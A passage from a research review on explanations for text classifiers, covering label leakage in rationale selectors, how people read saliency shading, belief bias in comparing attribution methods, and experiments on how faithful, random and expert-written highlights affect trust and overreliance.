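| Product reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

The patterns contain some information about the label, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used it. For example, if critics tend to put praise and blame in different places, a selector that simply marks good evidence will produce different patterns for the two labels. The FRESH results also suggest an explanation of this kind, since its selector never learns from the predictor and so isn't trained to develop a code. The larger figures for Lei and colleagues' model on film reviews give more reason to suspect one.

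One remedy is to withhold from the selector any information it could encode. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a method that selects features in rounds, basing each choice only on the features already selected. Its selections provably can't encode the label or any feature left out. The method is meant for many kinds of data, but it has to make its first choice before it has any information about the input. That seems reasonable for a medical record, where the patient's age is always in the same field, but much less so for a film review, which has no fixed fields.

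### Evidence for a decision already made

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps, in a method they call predict-select-verify. The predictor labels the full text, a selector then picks some words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same label to those words alone. The highlight can't influence the original label, so encoding a label in the choice of words would serve no purpose, and accuracy doesn't suffer. Readers are right to take the highlight as supporting evidence.

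The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, though. The name model scores "superb performance" at +0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62 and the label "positive", so Highlight A passes the check. A reader could still conclude from it that the model depends on praise.

They propose making the highlight contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than some particular alternative. So the user names another label and marks words that she thinks support it. If the predictor assigns the other label to those words alone, the system looks for the smallest addition that restores the original label.

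This works well on the invented review because it shows the reader a different word for each model. Suppose the reader thinks that "thin plot" should have made the review negative. Both models do give those two words a negative score, −0.6. For the name model, "Hanks" is the only single word that makes the score positive when added, raising it to +1.8. For the praise model, the only such word is "superb", which raises the score to +2.0.

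A BERT classifier labelled a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, it labelled the story as business. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the label back to science and technology. Jacovi and Goldberg give examples like this but do not test whether the method gives readers more accurate beliefs.

### Whether the argument covers attribution scores

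The coding problem mostly doesn't apply to attribution methods. Gradients, for instance, come from a model that has already processed the full text, and no predictor takes the resulting highlight as input. A code is a risk only when an explainer learns which words to select from how well a predictor performs with them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* analyses explainers of this kind.

Readers can attribute human reasons to any highlight. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) extend this point to many explanation methods in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, and hold that an explanation's success depends on what the reader understands as well as on what it contains. But Jacovi and Goldberg find it hard to say what readers should take from shading, because the scores behind it don't correspond to any step in the model's decision. They suggest two possibilities.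 If the scores are turned into a highlight with a cut-off, readers may take the highlighted words as evidence, though not necessarily sufficient evidence. If the shading shows the scores themselves, it amounts to a set of comparisons, such as that "Hanks" mattered more than "superb".

The second reading can be tested, by asking people how important they think a shaded word was to the model.

### How people read shaded words

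In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences each. The workers believed that a model was classifying the sentiment, but the researchers had shaded the words at random in different strengths of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers separated the effect of the colour from the effects of other features, allowing for workers who gave high or low ratings throughout.

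A second study repeated the first with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again with random shading. A third study, with 60 people, used English reviews and real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which features, other than colour, had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Feature | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
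|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| How far into the experiment the sentence came | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's shade within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Emotional strength of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
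| How common the word is | no | no | yes |

Colour had by far the largest effect in the first study, so people mostly read the shading as intended. But in English, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Some of the other distortions were large. In the German study, a word in full capitals received a rating about one point higher than a lower-case word with the same shading, although this estimate is very uncertain. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point. Time expressions such as "today" scored about one point above punctuation marks, and numbers about 0.8 above them. (These are conversions from the continuous scale of the statistical model, using the average width of a rating step.)

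The effect of a word's emotional strength matters most for plausibility. In the first study, participants gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than neutral words with the same shading. Schuff and colleagues think participants were partly answering an easier question, how important the word would be to them. Some comments support this. For example, one participant couldn't see why a red full stop would matter and gave it a 3 despite the colour. But the effect didn't reappear with real scores, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the effect of word length.

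Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the distortions. One was to adjust the colours in advance. Let $u(s, x)$ be the importance that their statistical model expects people to see in a word with shading $s$ and features $x$, such as its length. The expected distortion is

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ describes a neutral reference word. The procedure lightens a word if $b$ is positive, darkens it if $b$ is negative, and goes round the sentence repeatedly, because changing one shade alters the ranks of the others. The second way was to replace the colours with a bar for each word. All bars have the same width and a fixed maximum height, so a long word gets no extra area.

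Bars removed the effect of word length. Colour correction removed the drift in ratings over the experiment but left a different distortion from word length. Neither remedy helped with most of the other features. Bars may also be unpleasant to use. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study of medical documents, bar length produced the most frustration and effort of the displays compared.

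The shading of neighbouring words can also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same rating question with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. Sixty-four people saw random shading. When a word formed a familiar phrase with the word to its left, as "York" does with "New", its rating moved towards the neighbour's shade. When the neighbour was unrelated, the rating moved away from its shade, so a word looked less important next to a darker one.

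Another 36 people saw real scores from a Shapley method. Word length again distorted the ratings, but none of the three neighbour effects that had been significant with random shading was significant here. The only significant one came from words to the right within a phrase, which had shown no effect before. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the neighbour effects changed because real scores for neighbouring words depend on each other. They describe the study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, which seems right, but a designer can't tell from it which way to correct the shading.

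### Belief bias in comparisons of attribution methods

The participant who marked down the red full stop may have been showing belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. A standard example is the argument that all birds are animals and no animal can fly, so no bird can fly. This is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. Time pressure strengthens the bias, which is a concern for studies with crowd workers, who earn more by working fast.

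González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that belief bias can distort comparisons of attribution methods. In a common test, people predict a model's answer. If the model is usually right, they can do well by working out the right answer themselves.

They therefore compared a good question-answering model with one whose behaviour nobody would expect. Both used BERT, but the researchers had trained the second to find the question's last word in the passage and answer with its first occurrence. Asked when the Latin version of "Norman" was first recorded, it would pick "recorded" instead of a date. Some passages also included a sentence added to mislead models but not people.

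The 123 participants saw either no highlights or highlights on the ten words that scored highest under plain gradients or integrated gradients. They predicted the model's answer and then saw it. The table leaves out each person's first 15 questions, which served as practice.

| Model and passages | Matched the model: no highlights | Matched the model: gradients | Matched the model: integrated gradients | Gave the correct answer: no highlights | Gave the correct answer: gradients | Gave the correct answer: integrated gradients |
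|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary | 45% | 79% | 84% | 46% | 81% | 88% |
| Good model, misleading sentence | 38% | 49% | 52% | 48% | 60% | 35% |
| Last-word model, ordinary | 16% | 69% | 58% | 48% | 6% | 22% |
| Last-word model, misleading sentence | 12% | 72% | 63% | 34% | 15% | 18% |

A researcher who tested only the good model on ordinary passages would have preferred integrated gradients, but with the last-word model, plain gradients did better by 11 percentage points on the same passages. Highlights did change what people expected of a strange model. Without them, people did not discover the last-word rule even after seeing the model's answers, and kept giving the correct answer about half the time.

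The first row is the hardest to interpret because highlights nearly doubled the rate at which people matched the good model, but raised the rate of correct answers just as much. The highlighted words may simply have shown people where to look in the passage.

In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. They correctly chose the good model over the last-word model 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced the last-word model with a mediocre one, which scored about 20 points below the good model but whose mistakes were more ordinary than the last-word model's. Accuracy was still 85% with gradients but fell to 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing.

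The participants also wrote down how they expected the worse model to fail. In the harder comparison, half of the comments on integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for gradients. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients could still be the more faithful method, and that an engineer might make good use of words that puzzled the crowd workers. The experiments show that the winner of a human evaluation can depend on how closely the tested model agrees with people, but they covered only two methods, one dataset and a deliberately odd model, so they can't establish which method is better in general.

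### What a rating measures

When people rate a highlight as a good explanation, they are mostly judging whether the highlighted words look like reasons to them and whether the display is easy to read, not whether the model used those words.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews, then had a language model write explanations around the cues they mentioned. In a study, 166 participants rated these written explanations higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. But the researchers had built the written explanations to match how people already think about fake reviews, so the higher ratings are weak evidence that people understood the classifier better.

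To measure understanding, researchers need cases where the model and the reader would give different answers. A reader who sees "Hanks gives" highlighted for the name model and understands the highlight should expect the model to label "Hanks sleepwalks through a dull thriller" as positive. She might well predict this correctly and still rate the highlight one out of five.

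## Trust in faithful and random highlights

Researchers can test whether faithfulness affects trust by keeping the classifier the same and changing only which words are highlighted. Random words are a convenient comparison because their highlights look like any others but have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used random highlights in an experiment on offensive tweets that measured self-reported trust and reliance.

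### Judging the same tweets twice

Participants played the part of a social media administrator at a company that targets people aged 15 to 20. Each person went through three steps:

1. Label 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, without help.
2. Label 15 "very similar" tweets, this time with a classifier's label next to each one. These were in fact the same tweets.
3. Answer questions about understanding the system and trusting it.

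Of the 327 people who took part, 286 gave valid answers. Each person saw one of three classifiers with one of three displays (faithful highlights, random highlights or no highlights). That makes nine groups, with about 32 valid participants in each if the groups were equal in size.

The tweets came from a public dataset, and the researchers kept only those with at least three annotators, all of whom agreed on the label. The best classifier was a neural network that labelled 97% of test tweets correctly. The worst was the same network trained with every label reversed, so it was right only 3% of the time. The middle classifier originally added up word weights, like the name model. Papenmeier and colleagues then set every positive weight to +1 and every negative weight to −1, which brought its accuracy to 76%. The same change would make "performance" count as much as "Hanks" in the name model.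 Over 15 tweets, the best classifier made about one mistake, the middle one made three or four, and the worst got nearly everything wrong.

Each highlight consisted of four words from a tweet, and the tweets averaged 14 or 15 words. For the two networks, the faithful highlights came from L2X, a program that learns to select the words that carry the most information about a classifier's output. For the middle classifier, they came from its word weights. Every word in a tweet was equally likely to appear in a random highlight.

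### How faithful the highlights were

Papenmeier and colleagues tested the highlights before showing them to anyone. They gave each classifier only the highlighted words and counted how often it chose the same label as for the whole tweet. This sufficiency test compares labels rather than probabilities. Half the tweets were offensive, so guessing would match the original label about 50% of the time.

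| Classifier's accuracy | Same label from one faithful word | Same label from four faithful words | Same label from one random word | Same label from four random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 98% | 58% | 74% |
| 76% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 77% |
| 3% | 97% | 97% | 59% | 72% |

The random highlights were clearly worse, but they still carried some information. Four words chosen at random from an average tweet include any particular word about 28% of the time, so they sometimes include the insult that decided the label. The participants also saw only ten sets of 15 tweets. For the best classifier, random words gave the same label 53% of the time in two of the sets and 93% of the time in another. Some people in the random group therefore saw highlights that were nearly as sufficient as the faithful ones, which probably made the groups' answers more alike.

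The near-perfect scores of the faithful highlights are less impressive than they look. In a classifier that only adds up weights, almost any word that favors the predicted label will produce that label by itself, even if it mattered little in the whole tweet.

### What people said about their trust

The trust score is the average of 19 questionnaire items, one of which was about how predictable the system was. Participants also rated how well they understood the system, from 1 to 5.

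| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Understanding | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

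The classifier's accuracy affected trust the most. Every group with the most accurate classifier reported more trust than any group with the middle one, and every group with the middle one reported more than any group with the least accurate.

Highlights never raised self-reported trust. With the best classifier, both kinds lowered it from 3.0 to 2.7. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports that the best classifier without highlights scored significantly higher than any other system. With the middle classifier, faithful highlights made no difference and random ones lowered trust significantly, from 2.6 to 2.2. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people paid more attention to the middle classifier because it made more mistakes, and that faithful highlights at least gave them some idea of the reasons. They attribute the loss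 of trust in the best classifier to highlights that broke people's expectations.

Random highlights had an even larger effect on how well people felt they understood the middle classifier. People who saw them rated their understanding at 2.9 on average, compared with 3.7 for those who saw no highlights. Faithful highlights made little difference, with an average rating of 3.8.

The predictability ratings suggest that questionnaire answers may not measure what they are meant to. The worst network always gives the opposite label to the best one, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted it just as well, but people rated its predictability about one point lower. They seem to have rated how often the system agreed with them instead. The 19 trust items also cover things that have little to do with the highlights, such as people's general readiness to trust and their familiarity with automated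 systems. Averaging all the items may hide part of any change in what people thought of this classifier.

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can't trick users into trusting a bad classifier. Their result supports this for a classifier that contradicts people on nearly every tweet, minutes after they labelled the same tweets themselves. It provides little evidence about models like the name model, which is right often enough to seem competent.

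### What people did

To measure reliance, Papenmeier and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after seeing the classifier's labels. They took a switch from the right answer to the classifier's wrong one as a sign of trust, though it is also overreliance. A switch from the classifier's wrong label to the right one counted as mistrust. They divided the number of switches of each kind by the number of chances to make one.

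| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Switched to the classifier's wrong label | Switched to the classifier's right label | Switched from the classifier's wrong label to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 97% | Random | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 97% | None | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 76% | Faithful | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 76% | Random | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
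| 76% | None | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 3% | Faithful | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Random | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3% | None | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The results were most striking for the best classifier. People followed its wrong labels six times as often with faithful highlights as with none, a statistically significant difference. With random highlights, the rate fell in between. On its face, this suggests that highlights cause overreliance and that faithful ones cause more of it than random ones.

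Each person had only about one chance to agree with a mistake by the best classifier. With 32 people in a group, rates of 0.36, 0.17 and 0.06 come from roughly 11, 5 and 2 people. The mistakes were also on different tweets in the ten sets, so only about three people in each group would have seen the same one. One or two tweets with debatable official labels could explain a fair part of the gap. Some people may also have reconsidered a tweet because a highlight drew their attention to a crude word they had missed the first time, which isn't quite the same as trusting the classifier.

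The middle classifier made three or four mistakes per person, so its figures are based on several times as many chances to overrely. The rates of trust were almost identical, at 0.13 with random highlights, 0.12 with faithful highlights and 0.11 with none. Papenmeier and colleagues write that faithful highlights had the highest rate for this classifier, which contradicts their table, but the difference is too small to matter much. The better-supported result is therefore that highlights made little difference to overreliance, and the dramatic one needs a replication with more mistakes per person.

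The thesis also reports that, by this measure, people trusted the best classifier without highlights less than they trusted the worst classifier, which was wrong about nearly every tweet. This makes it doubtful that the measure captured trust in that case. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results ambiguous, note their high variance and ask for the measure to be validated.

The second column matters too, because good reliance means accepting the classifier's right labels and rejecting its wrong ones. Without highlights, people switched to the best classifier's right label 26% of the time and to its wrong label 6% of the time. With faithful highlights, the rates were 32% and 36%, so people accepted corrections no more often than mistakes. For all three classifiers, the gap between the two rates was widest without highlights. This result counts against highlights if it holds up, but people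 could switch to a right label only after getting a tweet wrong on their own, and every annotator had agreed on these tweets. Some of those first answers were probably slips that people would have corrected on a second reading anyway.

Random highlights may have helped in one respect. People who made the same mistake as the middle classifier changed their answer 19% of the time when they saw random highlights, compared with 9% for faithful highlights and 5% for none. The nonsensical highlights may have made them look again. Such cases were rare, because the person and the classifier had to get the same tweet wrong.

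### Reported trust against reliance

People who saw no highlights reported the most trust in the best classifier but were the least likely to follow its mistake. Those who saw faithful highlights reported less trust but followed the mistake more often.

Papenmeier and colleagues offer an explanation based on a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues. In that study, people complied with a request less often when it came without a reason, but an empty reason worked almost as well as an informative one. When complying had more serious consequences, people were attentive and the content of the reason began to matter. Participants might have clicked through the tweets without much attention, then been more attentive when they filled in the questionnaire.

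The mere presence of a reason explains only part of the data. If people had responded to that alone, random highlights should have worked about as well as faithful ones, but the rates were 0.17 and 0.36 respectively. Perhaps people read the highlighted words just closely enough to notice whether they made sense. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that many participants in their online study of a decision-support system spent little time on the explanations, which gives some reason to think that inattention is common.

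A simpler explanation may also be that the two measures disagree because they measure different things. The questionnaire measures a person's impression of the system after 15 tweets, while the switching rate for the best classifier depends on what the person did with the one tweet it got wrong. It is sensible to think highly of a classifier that is nearly always right and still reject its single mistake. Developers should hope for high reported trust with low overreliance, and the two seem contradictory only because both measures are labeled "trust".

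Other studies have found different mismatches between trust and reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links a language model's answers about research papers to the evidence in them. The 26 participants reported significantly less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. One proposed explanation is time pressure, which left several participants little room to edit the model's answers. With so few participants, the study could also easily have missed a modest change in reliance.

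*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust, lists one study by Wang and Yin in which self-reported trust rose but trust shown in behaviour stayed the same, and another by Rechkemmer and Yin in which both rose. Researchers therefore can't assume that self-reports and behaviour will agree, or that they will differ in a particular direction. To find out whether people will follow a bad prediction, a study should measure reliance and include enough wrong predictions to make that measurement useful.

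### What a random highlight cannot separate

Highlighting random words is a good control for the effect of highlighting itself. If people had trusted a classifier more with random highlights than with none, the choice of words could not have been the reason. The questionnaire responses showed no sign of such an increase for any of the three classifiers.

Random highlights are a poor control for faithfulness, because random words are usually implausible as well as unfaithful. Four words drawn from "Hanks gives a truly superb performance in a thin plot" might be "gives a in plot", and a reader who knows nothing about the classifier can see that this is a silly reason for any label. A faithful highlight for a good detector of offensive language will often contain the offensive words, which people would also mark. So when trust in the middle classifier fell from 2.6 to 2.2, people could have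 been reacting entirely to how the highlights looked.

Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say future research should test whether people also accept explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful. In the invented review, highlighting "superb performance" for the name model would be such an explanation. Comparing "superb performance" with "gives a" for the same model would vary plausibility while keeping both highlights unfaithful. Comparing "Hanks gives" with "gives a" would come closer to testing faithfulness alone, since both look odd to most readers and only the first contains the word the model relied on.

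Nobody rated how plausible the faithful highlights in the experiment were. Papenmeier and colleagues suspect that some of the best classifier's highlights puzzled people because the network relied on statistical patterns that a person wouldn't think of as causes. If so, that classifier's faithful and random highlights both seemed strange, which would help explain why people reported the same trust with either.

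Under the account of warranted trust by Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, whether people were right to trust the middle classifier less depends on what they relied on it for. Its labels were just as accurate with random highlights as with faithful ones. If people relied on it only for correct labels, their trust fell although the classifier had become no worse at providing them. If they also relied on it for a faithful explanation of how it chose those labels, they were right to trust it less. The questionnaire doesn't show which was the case.

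Designers can also influence trust by changing things other than words. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment, without highlighted text, in which additions to an explanation led people to support a biased model.

### Related experiments on text

Papenmeier and colleagues published a follow-up, *It's Complicated*, in 2022. The 2023 survey classes its result for self-reported trust as mixed, which also fairly describes the first experiment. The survey classes the behavioural result of a 2019 experiment by Schmidt and Biessmann as positive, so the literature doesn't support a general rule that explanations leave trust unchanged or lower it.

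A study of a quite different task supports the finding that accuracy matters more than explanations. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues asked people to estimate jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI system. They varied the system's accuracy and whether its explanations were human-like. Trust was significantly higher when the system was accurate, while human-like explanations did not generally affect it. With the accurate system, self-reported trust rose over the 20 cases and behavioural trust did not decline. Papenmeier and colleagues couldn't have seen such a change because they showed people only 15 tweets and asked about trust once. They suggest that further work study how trust develops over time.

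On a task closer to theirs, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* also found no significant effect of highlights on people's accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model. The highlights changed the kinds of errors people made and made the task less mentally demanding. In the fake-review study by Naveed and colleagues, the few participants who saw an advantage in highlighted words likewise tended to mention speed or efficiency. Highlights may therefore be useful to a moderator with hundreds of posts to read, as long as nobody relies on them to catch the classifier's mistakes.

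The toxicity result fits the middle classifier's figures better than the best classifier's. Neither faithful nor random highlights made much difference to how often people agreed with the middle classifier when it was wrong. It made three or four errors in 15 tweets, so people had more chances to be misled than with the best classifier.

*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a study of hate speech, found self-reported trust to be much less sensitive to mistakes than Papenmeier and colleagues did. Participants rated explanations of individual classifications, and their trust ratings for wrong classifications were 96% to 98% as high as for correct ones. In Papenmeier and colleagues' tweet experiment, average trust among people who saw no highlights fell from 3.0 with the best classifier to 2.0 with the worst. The two results are compatible because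 people who have just labelled 15 tweets themselves can hardly miss that a system disagrees with nearly all their labels, but a single wrong label is easy to overlook, particularly when a reader hasn't already committed to an answer.

The same study reports that participants couldn't reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. However, it defined faithfulness as agreement with the human rationales in HateXplain, which is closer to plausibility as the annotators saw it. If that finding is right, even the difference between good and bad reasons for a label is less obvious to readers than the contrast between an insult and four random words would suggest.

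## Trust in plausible highlights that do not reflect the model

Highlights made by people but presented as the AI's are the closest available test of whether people trust a model too much when its highlights look good but are unrelated to its predictions. These highlights look like good reasons, but they match what the model used only by coincidence. Random highlights can't test this because four random words rarely look like a reason.

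Measuring whether plausible but unfaithful highlights inflate trust requires a baseline. For a designer deciding whether to show highlights at all, the relevant baseline is how much people trust the model without them. But to show that unfaithfulness causes the extra trust, the comparison must be with faithful highlights.

### Human highlights on reading questions

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages. Each person answered four questions and explained each answer, either by highlighting parts of the passage or in writing. This produced 74 highlights and 82 written explanations. The participants answered 88.5% of the questions correctly.

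The researchers also had a large version of BERT answer such questions. One question was what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the passage, his son gave him the title "Khagan", and he was also declared founder of the Yuan dynasty after his death. BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". To highlight the words behind BERT's answers, the researchers used integrated gradients and conservative LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers.

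The machine highlights didn't overlap much with the human ones. If $R$ is the set of words that a person marked and $y_i$ is the score that the attribution method gives to word $i$, the measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\left(1 - |1 - y_i|\right)$$

For scores between 0 and 1, the measure is the average machine score of the words the person marked. When the person and BERT were both right or both wrong, it was 21.55% for conservative LRP and 23.68% for integrated gradients. When only the person or only BERT was right, it was 15.86% for conservative LRP and 20.82% for integrated gradients.

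These low figures show that the methods gave little weight to the words people marked, but not necessarily that they highlighted different words. The figures are not the share of words in common. Suppose a person marks "truly superb performance" in the invented film review, and a method gives those three words scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and every other word zero. The method has picked out exactly the words the person marked, but the overlap is only 20%.

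People had marked 14.57 words on average, so the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words in each machine highlight. They hoped this would make the machine highlights look more human. With this limit, conservative LRP overlapped more with the human marks than integrated gradients did.

### Judging eight answers, half of them wrong

Another 136 people each judged whether eight answers were correct. Four were right and four were wrong, but the researchers didn't reveal this. They told everyone that an AI had produced the answers and the explanations, because people often consider predictions fairer and more trustworthy if they think a person made them. Anyone who judged all eight answers correctly earned a bonus of £0.50.

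The study had nine groups of 15 or 16 people. Five groups saw the same passages with human highlights, highlights from one of the two machine methods, a highlight on the answer alone, or no highlight. The other four groups had a different set of questions, with explanations written by people, explanations by ChatGPT, supporting sentences taken from the passage, or no explanation. Pafla and colleagues analysed the two sets of groups separately.

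Participants rated the quality and helpfulness of the explanation after each answer. They found human highlights significantly more helpful than those from either machine method, and rated them 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But highlighting only the answer scored about as well as the human highlights. People may have mainly wanted to know where to look in the passage.

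These ratings depended more on whether the answer was correct than on who or what had made the highlight. People rated the quality of human highlights higher than that of integrated gradients only when the answer was correct. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people compare a highlight with the words they would have marked themselves. The researchers noticed that they had done this too when reviewing the machine highlights before the experiment.

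Participants answered a questionnaire about their trust in the AI once, at the end. The four groups with highlights did not differ significantly in trust or in satisfaction with the explanations. The only significant difference in trust was between two kinds of written explanation. People reported more trust with sentences taken from the passage than with ChatGPT's explanations.

Across all nine groups, people accepted 515 of 544 right answers and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%). Nine out of ten misjudgements were therefore cases of overreliance. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of each group's overreliance, calculated by applying this proportion to the group's misjudgements.

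| Display | Answers judged correctly | Estimated share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 92 of 128 (72%) | 51% |
| Answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (72%) | 51% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 (73%) | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (81%) | 35% |
| No highlights | 95 of 120 (79%) | 38% |

The differences in how often people judged answers correctly were not statistically significant. If they are real, human highlights and conservative LRP both increased overreliance compared with no highlights, even though people found conservative LRP much less helpful than human highlights. Plausibility would then poorly explain who accepted the wrong answers.

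Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw them judged the most answers correctly. They also took significantly longer than people who saw human highlights. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unhelpful highlights made people check the answers more thoroughly, as nonsensical random highlights may have done for offensive tweets. However, people with no highlights did almost as well, and the unhelpful highlights from conservative LRP brought no such benefit. It's at least as likely that integrated gradients made little difference to accuracy.

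### Small groups and a high error rate

The lack of a significant difference in trust is weak evidence that there was none. With 15 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, a very large effect. Helpfulness was easier to compare because each person rated it eight times. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect or rule out the effects on performance that are typical of this research, citing a standardised difference of 0.07 from a meta-analysis. Having an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would take about 3,200 people per group.

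The groups without explanations also supplied only performance and time data, so the experiment can't show whether human highlights raised trust compared with no highlights.

Among the 106 people who saw some kind of explanation, those who reported more trust in the AI tended to judge fewer answers correctly (correlation of −0.38). Helpfulness and satisfaction also correlated negatively with performance (−0.26 and −0.25). Pafla and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing explanations may lead people to accept wrong answers.

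These correlations are hard to generalise from because the 50% error rate strongly favours suspicious readers. Suppose a trusting reader accepts every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones, while a wary reader accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. When half the answers are wrong, the trusting reader judges 65% correctly and the wary reader 80%. When only one in ten is wrong, the trusting reader does better, with 93% against 88%. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate may explain part of the result.

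The direction of cause is also unclear. People filled in the trust questionnaire after judging the answers, so those who had spotted three or four mistakes had good reason to report less trust. Careful reading could have produced both the better judgements and the lower trust, regardless of the highlights. And since the correlation pools seven kinds of explanation, it is weak evidence about plausible highlights in particular.

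In the group with human highlights, people had also supplied the answers. The right answers were to questions that both BERT and people had answered correctly, but the wrong answers could differ between groups. A person's mistake might be more or less convincing than "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". If the group with human highlights accepted more wrong answers than the group with integrated gradients, the reason could be the answers rather than the highlights.

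The human highlights are less clearly unfaithful because the answers next to them did not come from BERT either. Someone who misread the passage and then marked the words that had misled them gave a fairly honest account of how they reached the answer. Participants wrongly thought an AI had produced the highlight, but it may still have shown them the actual reason for the mistake. A cleaner test would pair human highlights with a model's own predictions.

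### Expert highlights next to a model's own predictions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) did this for beer and book reviews. Participants labelled 50 reviews as positive or negative with help from an AI called Marvin, which was a RoBERTa classifier. Marvin was right about 42 reviews and wrong about 8, an accuracy of 84%, which was close to that of people working alone. Each group had about 100 people, so the experiment collected roughly 800 judgements of wrong predictions per group, compared with about 60 in the experiment on reading questions.

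Everyone who had help saw Marvin's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, and others also saw highlights from LIME. For one group, an author of the paper had chosen a short, convincing phrase in favour of each label, which the screen presented as Marvin's explanation. These expert highlights were plausible but independent of the model, while the labels and confidence scores were the same as for the groups that saw LIME.

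Bansal and colleagues compared expert and machine highlights in only one format, which they call adaptive. When Marvin's confidence was above its median of about 89%, the screen highlighted words for the predicted label only. Below that, it also highlighted words for the other label in a second colour. For the film review, the screen would highlight only "superb performance" when confidence was high, and would add "thin plot" when it was low.

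The team also gave people 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Highlights couldn't easily convey a logical argument, so an author wrote explanations of at most two sentences, partly by condensing those in a test-preparation book. For the other answer choices, the author made up supporting arguments in the same style. The team found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations for these questions, so they couldn't compare the written explanations with machine-generated ones.

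The table shows the results for adaptive explanations. The p-values are for the difference in overall accuracy between people who saw expert explanations and those who saw machine explanations.

| Task | Expert against machine, overall accuracy | Found expert explanations useful | Found machine explanations useful | Found the AI useful, expert explanations | Found the AI useful, confidence only |
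|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | No significant difference (p = 0.19) | 53% | 38% | 70% | 57% |
| Book reviews | No significant difference (p = 0.43) | 50% | 40% | 65% | 49% |
| LSAT questions | No machine explanations | – | – | 63% | 45% |

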